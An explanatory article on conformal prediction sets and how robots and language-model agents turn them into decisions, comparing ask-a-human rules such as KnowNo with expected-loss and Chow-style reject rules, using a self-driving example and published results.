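# Decision rules for robots and other agents whose classifiers return sets of labels

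## What a set of labels tells an agent and what it leaves undecided

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, a label from a fixed list. Most classifiers estimate a probability for every label and return the top label, the one with the highest estimate. A set-valued classifier can return more than one label for an input. Usually only one label is true, and the set, which statisticians call a prediction set, contains the plausible candidates.

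A classifier may return a set because the input doesn't contain enough information for anyone to name a single label. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Set-valued classification*, give the example of plant recognition from smartphone photographs. A botanist who can name a species from the plant itself can often give only a short list from a blurred picture of its flower. A classifier that has to name one species will get some of these pictures wrong however well it was trained. Sets are also useful in fields that tolerate almost no errors, such as medical diagnosis and aviation. A single-label classifier can hardly reach an error rate near zero, but a set-valued one can get close by returning longer lists.

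An older remedy is the reject option, which lets the classifier abstain on hard inputs. Abstaining loses information, because the output is the same for an object that is either a bag or an animal as for an object that could be anything.

A plant-recognition app can show its user a short list of possible labels and stop there, but a robot or other agent that acts on its own must choose an action, and a list of two labels does not determine which one. Suppose a self-driving vehicle sees an object on the road ahead that is a bag, an animal or a pedestrian. Its classifier gives these labels probabilities of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the prediction set is {bag, animal}.

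### How conformal prediction builds the set

The numbers 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 add up to one, as probabilities do, but training a neural network doesn't guarantee that its outputs match real frequencies. Objects that get 0.80 for "bag" might be bags only 60% of the time. Conformal prediction uses such a classifier to build sets of labels without assuming that its numbers are accurate. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, takes only a few lines of code. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes it for image classifiers roughly as follows.

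The designer picks a miscoverage level α, the largest acceptable share of missed labels, and sets aside n labelled calibration examples that the classifier did not see in training. Each example's score is one minus the probability that the classifier gave to its true label, so a high score means the classifier did badly on that example. The designer sorts the scores from low to high, rounds (n + 1)(1 − α) up to a whole number, and takes the score at that position as the threshold q. For a new input, the prediction set contains every label whose probability is at least 1 − q.

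Suppose the vehicle's designers have nine calibration objects (far too few in practice), and that the classifier gave their true labels these probabilities: 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.15. The scores are then 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.29, 0.55 and 0.85. With α = 0.1, the position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so q is the ninth score, 0.85, and a label needs a probability of at least 0.15 to stay in. "Bag" and "animal" pass and "pedestrian" does not. Other choices of α give other sets for the same object:

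| α | Position in the sorted scores | q | Lowest probability that stays in | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 (only 9 exist) | no limit | 0 | {bag, animal, pedestrian} |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.85 | 0.15 | {bag, animal} |
| 0.2 | 8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | {bag} |
| 0.4 | 6 | 0.16 | 0.84 | empty |

The classifier's probabilities are identical in all four rows, so the size of a set depends on the designer's α and the calibration sample as well as on the object on the road.

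*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks to give the intuition for why this works. The new object's true label also has a score, though nobody knows it yet. If the new object was drawn in the same way as the nine calibration objects, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The chance that it does not exceed the ninth calibration score is therefore at least 9 in 10, and when it does not, the set contains the true label.

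The same reasoning explains the "+ 1". There is a 1 in 10 chance that the new score is higher than all nine calibration scores, so no threshold taken from nine examples can guarantee 95% coverage. The rule therefore keeps every label, as in the top row of the table. Without the correction, the designers would compute 9 × 0.95 = 8.55, round up to the ninth score, and get 90% coverage instead of 95%.

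The coverage guarantee holds even if the classifier is too poor for its sets to be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets become random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the required coverage.

The choice of score therefore matters. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) proved that a single cut-off on the probabilities gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are correct. But according to Angelopoulos and Bates, that method tends to leave out the true label too often on hard groups of inputs and too rarely on easy ones. They describe an alternative, adaptive prediction sets, which adds labels from the most probable downwards until their total probability reaches a calibrated threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, the vehicle would add "bag" (0.80),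 then "animal" (0.99 in total), and stop, which happens to give the same set.

### What coverage guarantees

The formal guarantee is P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α, where X is a new input, Y its true label and C(X) the prediction set. Coverage is the share of inputs whose set contains the true label. The probability is an average over both the new input and the draw of the calibration sample.

Designers normally draw one calibration sample and keep using it, so the true coverage depends on which examples that sample happens to contain. Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of this coverage. For nine examples and α = 0.1, it implies that about 13% of calibration samples would leave the vehicle with true coverage below 80%. With 1,000 examples, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Designers can also add a safety margin to the threshold. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and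 colleagues (2023) calibrated KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's steps, on 400 examples and tightened the threshold so that the intended coverage would hold for 99% of such samples.

The average over inputs is the riskier of the two. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a method whose sets always contain the true label for group A and never do for group B. Its coverage is still 90%. Similarly, if 90% of the objects a vehicle classifies appear in daylight and 10% at night, its sets could miss the true label of every object at night and still meet a 90% guarantee.

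Sets with high overall coverage can also miss a rare label most of the time. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with two overlapping classes, one of which makes up 95% of the population. The sets contain the true label for nearly every member of the common class but can miss it for most members of the rare one. If pedestrians are 1% of the objects on a road, a method that never puts "pedestrian" in any set loses at most one percentage point of coverage. Sadinle and colleagues therefore recommend a separate error level for each class. This guarantees coverage for pedestrians specifically, but it requires enough calibration examples of every class.

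A designer cannot demand 90% coverage for each individual input without making assumptions about the data. Sadinle and colleagues note that, for continuous inputs, a method that achieved this for every possible distribution would have to return the full list of labels.

Overall coverage also doesn't measure coverage among sets of a particular size. A set with every label always includes the correct one, so all the misses occur among smaller sets. If 300 of 1,000 objects get all three labels and overall coverage is 90%, the 100 misses fall among the other 700 objects, and coverage there is about 86%. It may be lower still among sets with a single label, whose error rate needs its own formula. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest measuring coverage separately for each set size, which designers can do with any labelled test data.

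The guarantee is that the procedure produces sets that contain the true label for at least 90% of objects, on average. It does not follow that there is a 90% chance that this object is a bag or an animal. Hullman and colleagues found this misreading in the applied literature, where some researchers present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty, and they compare it to the familiar misreading of 95% confidence intervals. They also point out that a set does not indicate which of its members is more credible. The set {bag, animal} is the same whether the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.19 or 0.50 and 0.49.

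All of this assumes exchangeability, which is what "of a piece with" meant above. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a finite pool, which are not independent because each draw changes what is left. The assumption is therefore weaker than independence, but it is still easy to violate, for example by calibrating a vehicle in summer and driving it in snow. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), which applies the method to driving scenes, lists changes in weather, lighting and sensors as likely violations. Consecutive video frames are also likely to violate it, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

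Like conformal predictors, classifiers built on imprecise probabilities can return sets of labels. They use a collection of probability distributions (a credal set) instead of one, and return several labels when the distributions disagree about which label is most probable, for instance when the answer depends on the designer's choice of prior, as in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012). *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* (2025) proves that a conformal set can also be derived from a suitably chosen credal set, and Chau et al. (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, confirm the correspondence for split conformal classifiers.

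### Ambiguity and novelty

A prediction set with exactly one label is a singleton, a set with two or more is a several-label set, and a set with none is an empty set. Designers generally want as many singletons as possible, and *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) offers a score for that purpose.

A set with several labels can be read as a sign of ambiguity, meaning the input fits more than one label, and an empty set as a sign of novelty, meaning the input fits none. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) interpret the sets this way for two-class problems in *Classification with Reject Option*. They attribute ambiguity to overlapping classes and mistakes in the training labels, and novelty to rare objects and conditions that have changed since training. The difference matters because an agent can plan for a short list of possible labels, but an empty set gives it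 none to plan for.

However, the reading is unreliable for sets built by thresholding ordinary class probabilities. As *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) explains, the classifier's probabilities must add up to one across the labels it knows. If the vehicle encounters a fallen road sign, its classifier still divides the full probability among bag, animal and pedestrian. At least one of the three must get at least a third, which is above the 0.15 cut-off, so the set can never be empty, whatever is lying on the road.

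With the cut-off at 0.45 (the row for α = 0.2), the set is empty when no label reaches 0.45, for example when the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. That case is highly ambiguous, yet an empty set supposedly indicates novelty. A large α can even empty the set for an object that is quite probably a bag, as the bottom row of the table shows. Sadinle and colleagues name three sources of empty sets: large permitted error levels, classes that are easy to tell apart, and genuine anomalies.

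Hechtlinger and colleagues instead estimate, for each class separately, how common inputs like the new one are among that class's training examples, and they keep the class if the estimate exceeds a threshold. The road sign resembles no bag, animal or pedestrian, so its set is empty. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, however, the method's best-fitting class was correct for 72.1% of images, against 79% for the neural network that supplied the image features. At a coverage of only 50%, the sets averaged 2.7 labels and about a quarter of them were empty, even though every photograph belonged to one of the 1,000 classes.

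An empty set never contains the true label, so it always counts as a miss, and many designers want to avoid it. Sadinle and colleagues give two ways to do so. Designers can fill the empty set with the label from an ordinary classifier, or lower the thresholds step by step until every input has at least one label. Neither method reduces coverage, but both erase any warning the empty set contained, because the vehicle's planning software would receive a singleton that looks like any other. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a worse version of the problem. With a suitable score, the conformal set for an unfamiliar input is likely to be empty, but if designers adapt the same method to return one label, it can assign that label very high confidence. This happens because confidence rises as the other labels fit the input less well, and no label fits an unfamiliar object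 well.

### Rival candidates and several right answers

At most one of the labels in {bag, animal} is true. Multi-label classification can return a set that looks the same, but several of its labels can be true together, as when a camera image contains both a bag and a pedestrian. Chzhen and colleagues distinguish the two tasks by whether each training example has one label or several, and note that the probabilities must add up to one only when each example has one label.

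In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a set of labels names several objects or gives several possible names for one. One ImageNet photograph shows a banana, an orange and a Granny Smith apple, but its only official label is "banana". Another shows an antelope that might be an impala, a gazelle or a hartebeest. A classifier could return three labels for each photograph, and all three would be correct for the fruit but only one for the antelope.

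The labels can also be actions. In KnowNo, the language model proposes several next steps for the robot, and conformal prediction decides which of them stay in the set. If the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, the set may contain two steps, one of which could start a fire. Ren and colleagues assume in their main analysis that exactly one proposed step is correct, and they cover the case of several acceptable steps in an extension.

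When more than one step is valid, *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) distinguishes the options that satisfy an instruction from the one the user had in mind. If the instruction is to bring a soda and the set is {Coke, Sprite}, both options comply. The robot can pick either if the user would be happy with both, but if the user wanted the Coke, it risks bringing the wrong one. The paper also describes the set {Coke, Sprite, apple}. This set would count as a success by the usual measure because it contains what the user wanted, but the robot's question to the user would include the apple, which makes no sense as an option.

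When the labels are actions, a set with one label is already a decision. The vehicle's labels are objects, so even when the set contains only one, the vehicle still has to choose an action.

### The vehicle's options

For that step the vehicle needs a loss table, which records how bad each action would be for each object. The figures below, like the rest of the example, are invented, and only their relative size matters.

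| Action | Bag | Animal | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 40 | 1000 |
| Slow down | 2 | 4 | 100 |
| Stop | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Stopping has a loss of 6 whatever the object is, for example because of the delay and the risk that the car behind hits the vehicle. The action with the lowest loss is to keep speed for a bag, slow down for an animal, and stop for a pedestrian. The two labels in {bag, animal} call for different actions, so the set alone doesn't determine what the vehicle should do. If the set were {dog, deer} and slowing down were best for both, the vehicle could slow down without identifying which animal it was.

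The vehicle has several ways to proceed. It can send the image and the two candidate labels to a human operator, and do something safe in the meantime. It can ignore the prediction set and weight the losses by the original probabilities, 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, which means including the pedestrian label that the set excluded. It can ignore the probabilities and compare each action's worst loss over the two labels in the set. Or it can put off the choice, take another image from closer up or from a different angle, and classify the object again.

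## Ask a human whenever the set holds more than one label

The simplest rule is for the agent to act when its prediction set holds one label and ask a person otherwise. With α = 0.1, the vehicle's set is {bag, animal}, so it would send the image to an operator and slow down until an answer arrives. With α = 0.2, the set is {bag}, so the vehicle would keep its speed without asking.

The rule needs no loss table, and it works even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate. If the person answers correctly, the agent can go wrong only when the set misses the true label, and conformal prediction limits how often that happens. The person may also know something that no sensor can detect, such as which of two bowls on the counter they mean by "the bowl."

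### An alarm for every several-label set

*Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021) proposed an early version of the rule for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. The monitor accepts a label if it is the only one in the set. If the set holds several labels, the monitor rejects the input and raises an alarm so that a human can step in. It reports empty sets separately as a possible sign of a novel input, whereas several labels may only mean that the designer chose a smaller α than the classifier can support.

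One of the test images shows a 60 km/h speed limit sign. With α between 0.001 and 0.004, the set contains the limits 50, 60 and 80. Between 0.004 and 0.006 it contains 50 and 60, and between 0.006 and about 0.012 it contains only 60. Whether the photograph raises an alarm therefore depends on α.

The monitor's error and alarm rates show the same trade-off. The table gives results for traffic signs and for a wall-following robot that chooses among four movements. In both cases, the score measures how close an input is to the centre of each class.

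| Data | α | Sets that miss the true label | Sets with several labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-following robot | 0.01 | 0.2% | 45.8% |
| Wall-following robot | 0.02 | 1.5% | 13.4% |
| Wall-following robot | 0.062 | 7.1% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 0.01 | 1.2% | 8.7% |
| Traffic signs | 0.02 | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs | 0.038 | 3.8% | 0% |

Boursinos and Koutsoukos recommend the setting in the last row for each dataset, which is the smallest α that produces no sets with more than one label in the calibration data. With this setting, the monitor stops raising alarms, so no human is consulted and it becomes an ordinary classifier with a known error rate. The robot takes nine sensor readings a second, so an error rate of 7.1% means an error roughly every second and a half. At α = 0.01 the errors almost disappear, but the monitor would raise about four alarms a second, far more than anyone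 could answer.

A better score can reduce both the error rate and the share of sets with more than one label. With a score that compares each traffic sign with its nearest neighbours in the training data, no set held more than one label at an α of only 0.003, and the error rate was 0.3%.

The monitor's alarm doesn't use the labels in the set. Boursinos and Koutsoukos leave open how a system could use them when it can't reach a confident decision.

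### How KnowNo turns a set into a question

KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' planner for robots, shows the candidates to a human. For a single-step task, it works as follows.

1. A text prompt lists the objects the robot has detected, the user's instruction and a few examples from other scenes. The language model writes four different next steps.
2. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the options and labels them A to E.
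3. The model reads the list and has to name the correct option with a single letter. Its probabilities for the five letters become the scores.
4. Every option whose probability reaches the calibrated cut-off goes into the set.
5. If the set has one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the human picks the correct option from the set, or stops the robot if the correct one is missing. If the right answer is "an option not listed here", the human supplies the step.

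Scoring the letters of multiple-choice options avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences. A language model computes a sentence's probability word by word, so the score depends heavily on the sentence's length. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods in simulation, with a target success rate of 85%. When the instruction was vague about a number ("a few blocks"), the robot asked for help on 79% of tasks using letter scores and on every task using sentence scores.

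In the example of the two bowls and the microwave, suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and the model gives 0.50 to the plastic bowl, 0.38 to the metal bowl and 0.12 to the other three options together (these figures are invented). Both bowls stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the user wants. A robot that always followed the top label would have chosen correctly here, but if the first two figures were swapped, it would have put the metal bowl in the microwave.

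Calibration can't prevent every such accident. If the model gave the metal bowl 0.90, the set would contain only that bowl, and the robot would go ahead without asking. The guarantee only limits how often the correct option is missing from the set.

### From coverage to completed tasks

The proof that the robot reaches its target success rate is short. Let Y be the correct option and C the prediction set. There are three cases:

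- C contains only Y. The robot carries out Y.
- C contains Y and other options. The human picks Y, and the robot carries it out.
- C does not contain Y. The task fails.

The robot therefore succeeds whenever Y is in C, so P(success) = P(Y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − α. With α = 0.15, it completes at least 85% of tasks on average. The bound holds even with a poor language model, but the sets are larger, so the robot asks a human more often.

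The third case covers two outcomes. If C contains several wrong options, the human notices and stops the robot, so the task remains undone but nothing bad happens. If C contains a single wrong option, the robot carries it out and nobody checks. The bound applies to both outcomes together, so it can't be used to tell how many failures are dangerous.

A robot that asked a human about every step would also satisfy the guarantee, so the success rate alone can't show that the method is useful. Any test also has to report the help rate.

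The proof rests on several premises besides exchangeability:

- *The human answers correctly.* Ren and colleagues name this as a limitation. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) adds that KnowNo, because it takes correct answers for granted, does not address how to make its questions easy to answer.
- *The robot can carry out the chosen step.* A correct plan doesn't help if the gripper drops the bowl.
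- *The text prompt describes the scene correctly.* If the object detector misses the metal bowl, the language model never learns that there were two.

For plans with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences of decisions instead of single ones. When several options are acceptable at a step, the human must pick the one the model ranks highest, because the calibration covers only the sequence those choices produce.

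### What the 2023 robot tests found

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots with PaLM-2L, a Google language model from 2023. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the rates below are for an older generation of models.

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food onto two plates according to a person's tastes. Each trial had three items, and the prompt included only some of the person's likes and dislikes, so the robot often had to ask about the rest. The person was simulated and always answered correctly. In the other test, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. Its instructions were often ambiguous and sometimes unsafe.

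The comparison method, Simple Set, adds up the options' probabilities as adaptive prediction sets do, but it doesn't calibrate the threshold, so the researchers used simulations to find one at which Simple Set's plans were correct as often as KnowNo's. The two methods then differed mainly in how often they asked a human for help.

| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
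| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Most of the improvement in task completion came from asking for help at all. In the sorting test, help raised the share of completed tasks from 38% to 74% with KnowNo and to 72% with Simple Set. Calibration gave KnowNo its guarantee and lowered the rate of asking by 14 percentage points, measured per step in the sorting test and per task in the kitchen. But the sorting robot still asked at least one question in 46 of 50 trials.

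In the kitchen, the premise that the robot's actions succeed did not always hold. The plans met the 85% target, but the robot completed only 76% of the tasks because its physical actions succeeded only about 86% of the time. In the sorting test, the actions failed once in 50 trials, partly because the researchers had put clear tape on some of the toys so that the suction gripper could hold them. To satisfy the premise about perception, they also had to keep dark items that the object detector confused, such as peanut butter and a meat patty, out of the same scene.

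A robot can also succeed by guessing. In one kitchen task, the user said "put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers to choose from. KnowNo's set contained only one step, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The user wanted that, so the task counted as a success without human help. Ren and colleagues attribute the choice of drawer to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the user had meant the other drawer, the robot would have made the same choice and been wrong.

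In a run without the physical robot, the researchers replaced PaLM-2L with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that favoured the letters D and E whatever they stood for. The help rate rose from 67% to 86%, and 87% of plans were still correct. This fits the theory, which predicts that a robot with a worse model asks more questions but succeeds just as often.

*AmbiK* (2025), a benchmark of ambiguous kitchen tasks, reran KnowNo on 300 of KnowNo's original kitchen tasks and found a help rate of 80% and a success rate of 79%. The paper calls this consistent with the original results, although the help rate was higher than the 67% in the table above. The success rate was between the table's figures for completed tasks (76%) and correct plans (87%). KnowNo and the competing methods all did much worse on *AmbiK*'s own tasks, which are more complex. The paper suggests that KnowNo's high scores were partly due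 to simple and uniform test tasks.

### Getting the model to ask fewer needless questions

A robot asks needlessly when the instruction is clear but the model spreads its probability over several options. Liang and colleagues developed introspective planning to prevent this by having the model reason about the options before it scores them.

The method first builds a library of 400 example tasks. For each task, a person marks the valid options, and the language model writes out why they are valid. When the robot gets a new instruction, the software finds the three most similar tasks in the library and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then lists possible steps and reasons about each in the same style. The robot can then either form a prediction set from the letter probabilities, as KnowNo does, or let the model state its choice directly, with no calibration.

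Liang and colleagues tested both versions against KnowNo on 200 simulated household tasks that emphasized safety. All three used GPT-4 Turbo, and the calibrated methods had a target of 85%.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, calibrated | Introspective, uncalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's intended option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Help rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| Asked, among clear instructions | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
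| Wrong, among cases where it was certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |

When both methods were calibrated, introspective planning almost eliminated needless questions but probably didn't reduce the number of confident mistakes. KnowNo went ahead without asking on about 45 of the 200 tasks, and introspective planning did so on about 74. Applying the error rates in the last row to those tasks gives roughly 16 confident mistakes for each method, assuming that few sets were empty.

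The uncalibrated version did best on three of the four measures, and its help rate was only slightly higher than the calibrated version's. Liang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because only the calibrated version has a guarantee. But that guarantee assumes new tasks resemble the calibration tasks, and under the same assumption a designer can measure the uncalibrated version on held-out tasks. A result of 193 successes in 200 is good evidence that the true success rate is above roughly 93%. The advantage of calibration is that the designer can choose the target in advance and change it later, which isn't possible with a model that just outputs its choice.

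Other researchers reduce needless questions by training the model. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model so that conformal prediction yields smaller sets, and reports lower help rates than the methods it was compared with.

Recent work applies calibrated sets to vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses such a model to judge the predicted outcomes of a robot's possible actions. If the model's probabilities are poor, calibration makes the sets so large that the robot asks too often. The method therefore has the model first list what the user might have meant (for example, the left hole or the right one) and give each meaning a probability. This reduced the help rate while coverage stayed high. The paper also distinguishes unclear intent, which a user can clarify, from tasks beyond the robot's current skills, which call for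 more training rather than an answer. *CPNav* (2026) builds calibrated sets over the movements of a robot that searches for an object in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Robots that consult their teammates first

A team of robots can try to resolve an uncertain decision before asking a human. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) presents a planner called S-ATLAS, in which robots choose their actions one after another. Each robot's language model reads the task and the choices made so far, scores a fixed list of actions and produces a prediction set. If the set has more than one action, the robots start the round again in a different order. If the set still has more than one action after a limited number of reorderings, the robot asks a human.

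In one simulated task, three robots had to put away several objects, including a bottle of water inside a closed fridge. The first robot's set contained two actions, going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When a different robot went first, its set contained only going to the fridge, so it didn't need to ask a human. Changing the order of the robots led to single-action sets in two of the five scenarios tested, but five scenarios are too few to estimate how often this works.

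Planning one robot at a time reduces help requests even without reordering. With two robots and 28 possible actions each, a central planner must choose among 28 × 28 = 784 combinations. At a 90% target, the central planner's help rate was 88% with the language model Llama 2-7b and 30% with the newer Llama 3-8b. S-ATLAS, which plans one robot at a time, requested help on 29% and 8% of decisions, respectively. In a larger simulation of 110 household tasks, using GPT-3.5 and the same 90% target, S-ATLAS produced correct plans for about 95% of tasks and requested help on 4.4% of decisions.

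The reordering step raises a statistical problem. Wang, He and Kantaros argue that it leaves the guarantee intact because the calibration data can include different orders too. But the team keeps trying orders until one gives a singleton, so the order it ends up with isn't random. Three robots have six possible orders. Suppose five of them give a set of two actions, one of which is right, and the sixth gives a singleton with the wrong action. A randomly chosen order then has coverage of 5 in 6. A team that keeps reordering until it finds a singleton will end up with the wrong action, unless it runs out of attempts and asks a human.

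### Groups of language models that debate

The same rule can determine when a group of language models should hand a question to a person. Such groups often debate until they agree, but they can agree on a wrong answer. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) added a calibrated step between the debate and the final answer.

Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) answer a multiple-choice question, then revise their answers over three more rounds after reading summaries of one another's reasoning. Each model assigns a probability to every option, the software averages them, and a calibrated cut-off determines which options enter the set. If the set holds one option, the system gives that answer itself. If it holds several, a human expert receives the list. If it is empty, the question goes to full manual review, because there is no shortlist to send.

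After the final round in *From Debate to Decision*, the models unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 586 of 4,158 test questions. The paper's main result is that for 81.9% of those 586, the prediction set at α = 0.05 contained more than one option, so the rule would have sent the question to a human. The conference abstract says that the method "intercepts" these cases, but the full paper describes the figure as a retrospective check on the final round. In the version that stops at the first singleton, the system might already have given a wrong answer in an earlier round. The paper also says that the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to this version, for much the same reason that repeated reordering is a problem for robot teams.

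The rule also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 questions that the models had unanimously answered correctly. A human would therefore have reviewed about 1,575 unanimous answers to find 480 wrong ones.

The results varied widely by subject. In law, the rule flagged 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so a flag was almost no help in telling wrong answers from right ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of the 35 wrong answers.

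Simpler rules did about as well. Asking a human whenever the top label's probability was below 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and flagged 26.8% of the right ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the set has other advantages, its coverage guarantee and the shortlist for the human.

The separate route for empty sets can also take in ordinary questions, just as α = 0.4 gave the vehicle an empty set for an object that was probably a bag. For mathematics at α = 0.1, the cut-off in the final round was about 0.87. A question whose most probable answer had an average probability of 0.85 would therefore go to a full review as an anomaly, although the human might benefit from seeing that answer.

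### Questions that ignore the stakes

Whether the agent asks depends on the number of labels in the set, not on how bad a mistake would be. The agent must ask about {dog, deer} even though the vehicle should slow down for either animal. With α = 0.2 the set is {bag}, and the vehicle keeps its speed without asking. But the classifier still gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.01, and the loss table assigns a loss of 1,000 to keeping speed towards a pedestrian. That possibility alone adds an expected loss of 10, which is more than the certain loss of 6 from stopping.

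## Act on the probabilities instead of the set

The expected loss of 10 from a possible pedestrian comes from the classifier's probabilities, which the set {bag} doesn't contain. An agent that has the probabilities can combine them with the loss table and ignore the set.

A set leaves out information that can change the decision. Suppose the classifier gives bag, animal and pedestrian probabilities of 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 instead of 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. With a cut-off of 0.15, the set is {bag, animal} in both cases. But the expected loss from slowing down rises from 3.36 to 7.28, so the vehicle should now stop, which has a loss of 6.

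### The top label and the lowest expected loss

Two rules use the probabilities, and people often confuse them. The top-label rule treats the most probable label as true and takes the best action for it. The expected-loss rule averages each action's loss over the labels, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest average.

| Action | From bag (0.80) | From animal (0.19) | From pedestrian (0.01) | Expected loss |
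|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 7.6 | 10 | 17.6 |
| Slow down | 1.6 | 0.76 | 1 | 3.36 |
| Stop | 4.8 | 1.14 | 0.06 | 6 |

The agent keeps its speed under the top-label rule, because that is the best action for a bag, the most likely label, but it slows down under the expected-loss rule. Keeping speed is the right choice 80% of the time, but its expected loss is more than five times that of slowing down. Over half of the expected loss from keeping speed comes from a label with a probability of 1%.

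The two rules lead to the same choice when every mistake is equally bad, but they can differ when some mistakes are worse than others. Hullman and colleagues give a medical example. A photograph of a patient's skin may be more likely to show psoriasis than melanoma, but a doctor may still do better to follow up as if it were melanoma, because missing a melanoma wastes valuable time.

Evidence against the top-label rule therefore isn't evidence against the expected-loss rule. For example, Ren and colleagues' robots did poorly without human help, but they acted on their top option and had no loss table.

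### Chow's rule for refusing to classify

A classifier that may refuse to answer has one more possible action. According to Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues, the theory of when it should refuse goes back to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a version in which refusing carries a fixed penalty.

A correct label has a loss of 0, a wrong label 1, and a refusal c. If the top label has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, and no other label has a lower one. Refusing therefore has a lower expected loss than naming any label when 1 − p > c, or p < 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the classifier should refuse if its top label has a probability below 0.8. The vehicle's probability for "bag" is 0.80, so naming the bag and refusing have the same expected loss.

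Chow's rule is the expected-loss rule for a loss table in which all mistakes are equally bad. It doesn't require exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the classifier should answer in both cases.

### Where the size of the set points the wrong way

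Chow's rule depends on the probability of the top label. Whether a set is a singleton also depends on the second label, because the top label's probability must reach the cut-off and the second's must not. With a cut-off of 0.10 and a refusal cost of 0.2, Chow's rule and a rule that acts only on singletons can lead to opposite decisions.

| Probabilities | Chance that the top label is wrong | Chow's rule | Prediction set | Rule based on set size |
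|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, and eight labels at 0.05 each | 40% | Refuse | One label | Act |
| 0.85, 0.12 and 0.03 | 15% | Act | Two labels | Ask |

An agent that follows the rule based on set size acts on the riskier input and asks about the safer one. In the first row, the probability of a mistake is spread over so many labels that none reaches the cut-off. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) notes that single-label sets are often more accurate than other predictions in practice, but attributes this to the classifier's own measure of uncertainty rather than the conformal procedure.

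A cut-off of 0.80 would reproduce Chow's decisions in both rows. But no set could then hold two labels, and every refusal would be an empty set, which counts as a miss. Gangrade, Kag and Saligrama (2020) explain why this is a problem in *Selective Classification via One-Sided Prediction*. If a classifier refuses 15% of inputs and mislabels 1%, its miscoverage is 16%, so α limits refusals and mistakes together. If the classifier instead returned the full list of labels whenever it refused, α would limit only the mistakes, but the usual methods for making sets small would optimize the wrong quantity. They treat cutting a list from nine labels to two as an improvement, although the agent has to ask in either case.

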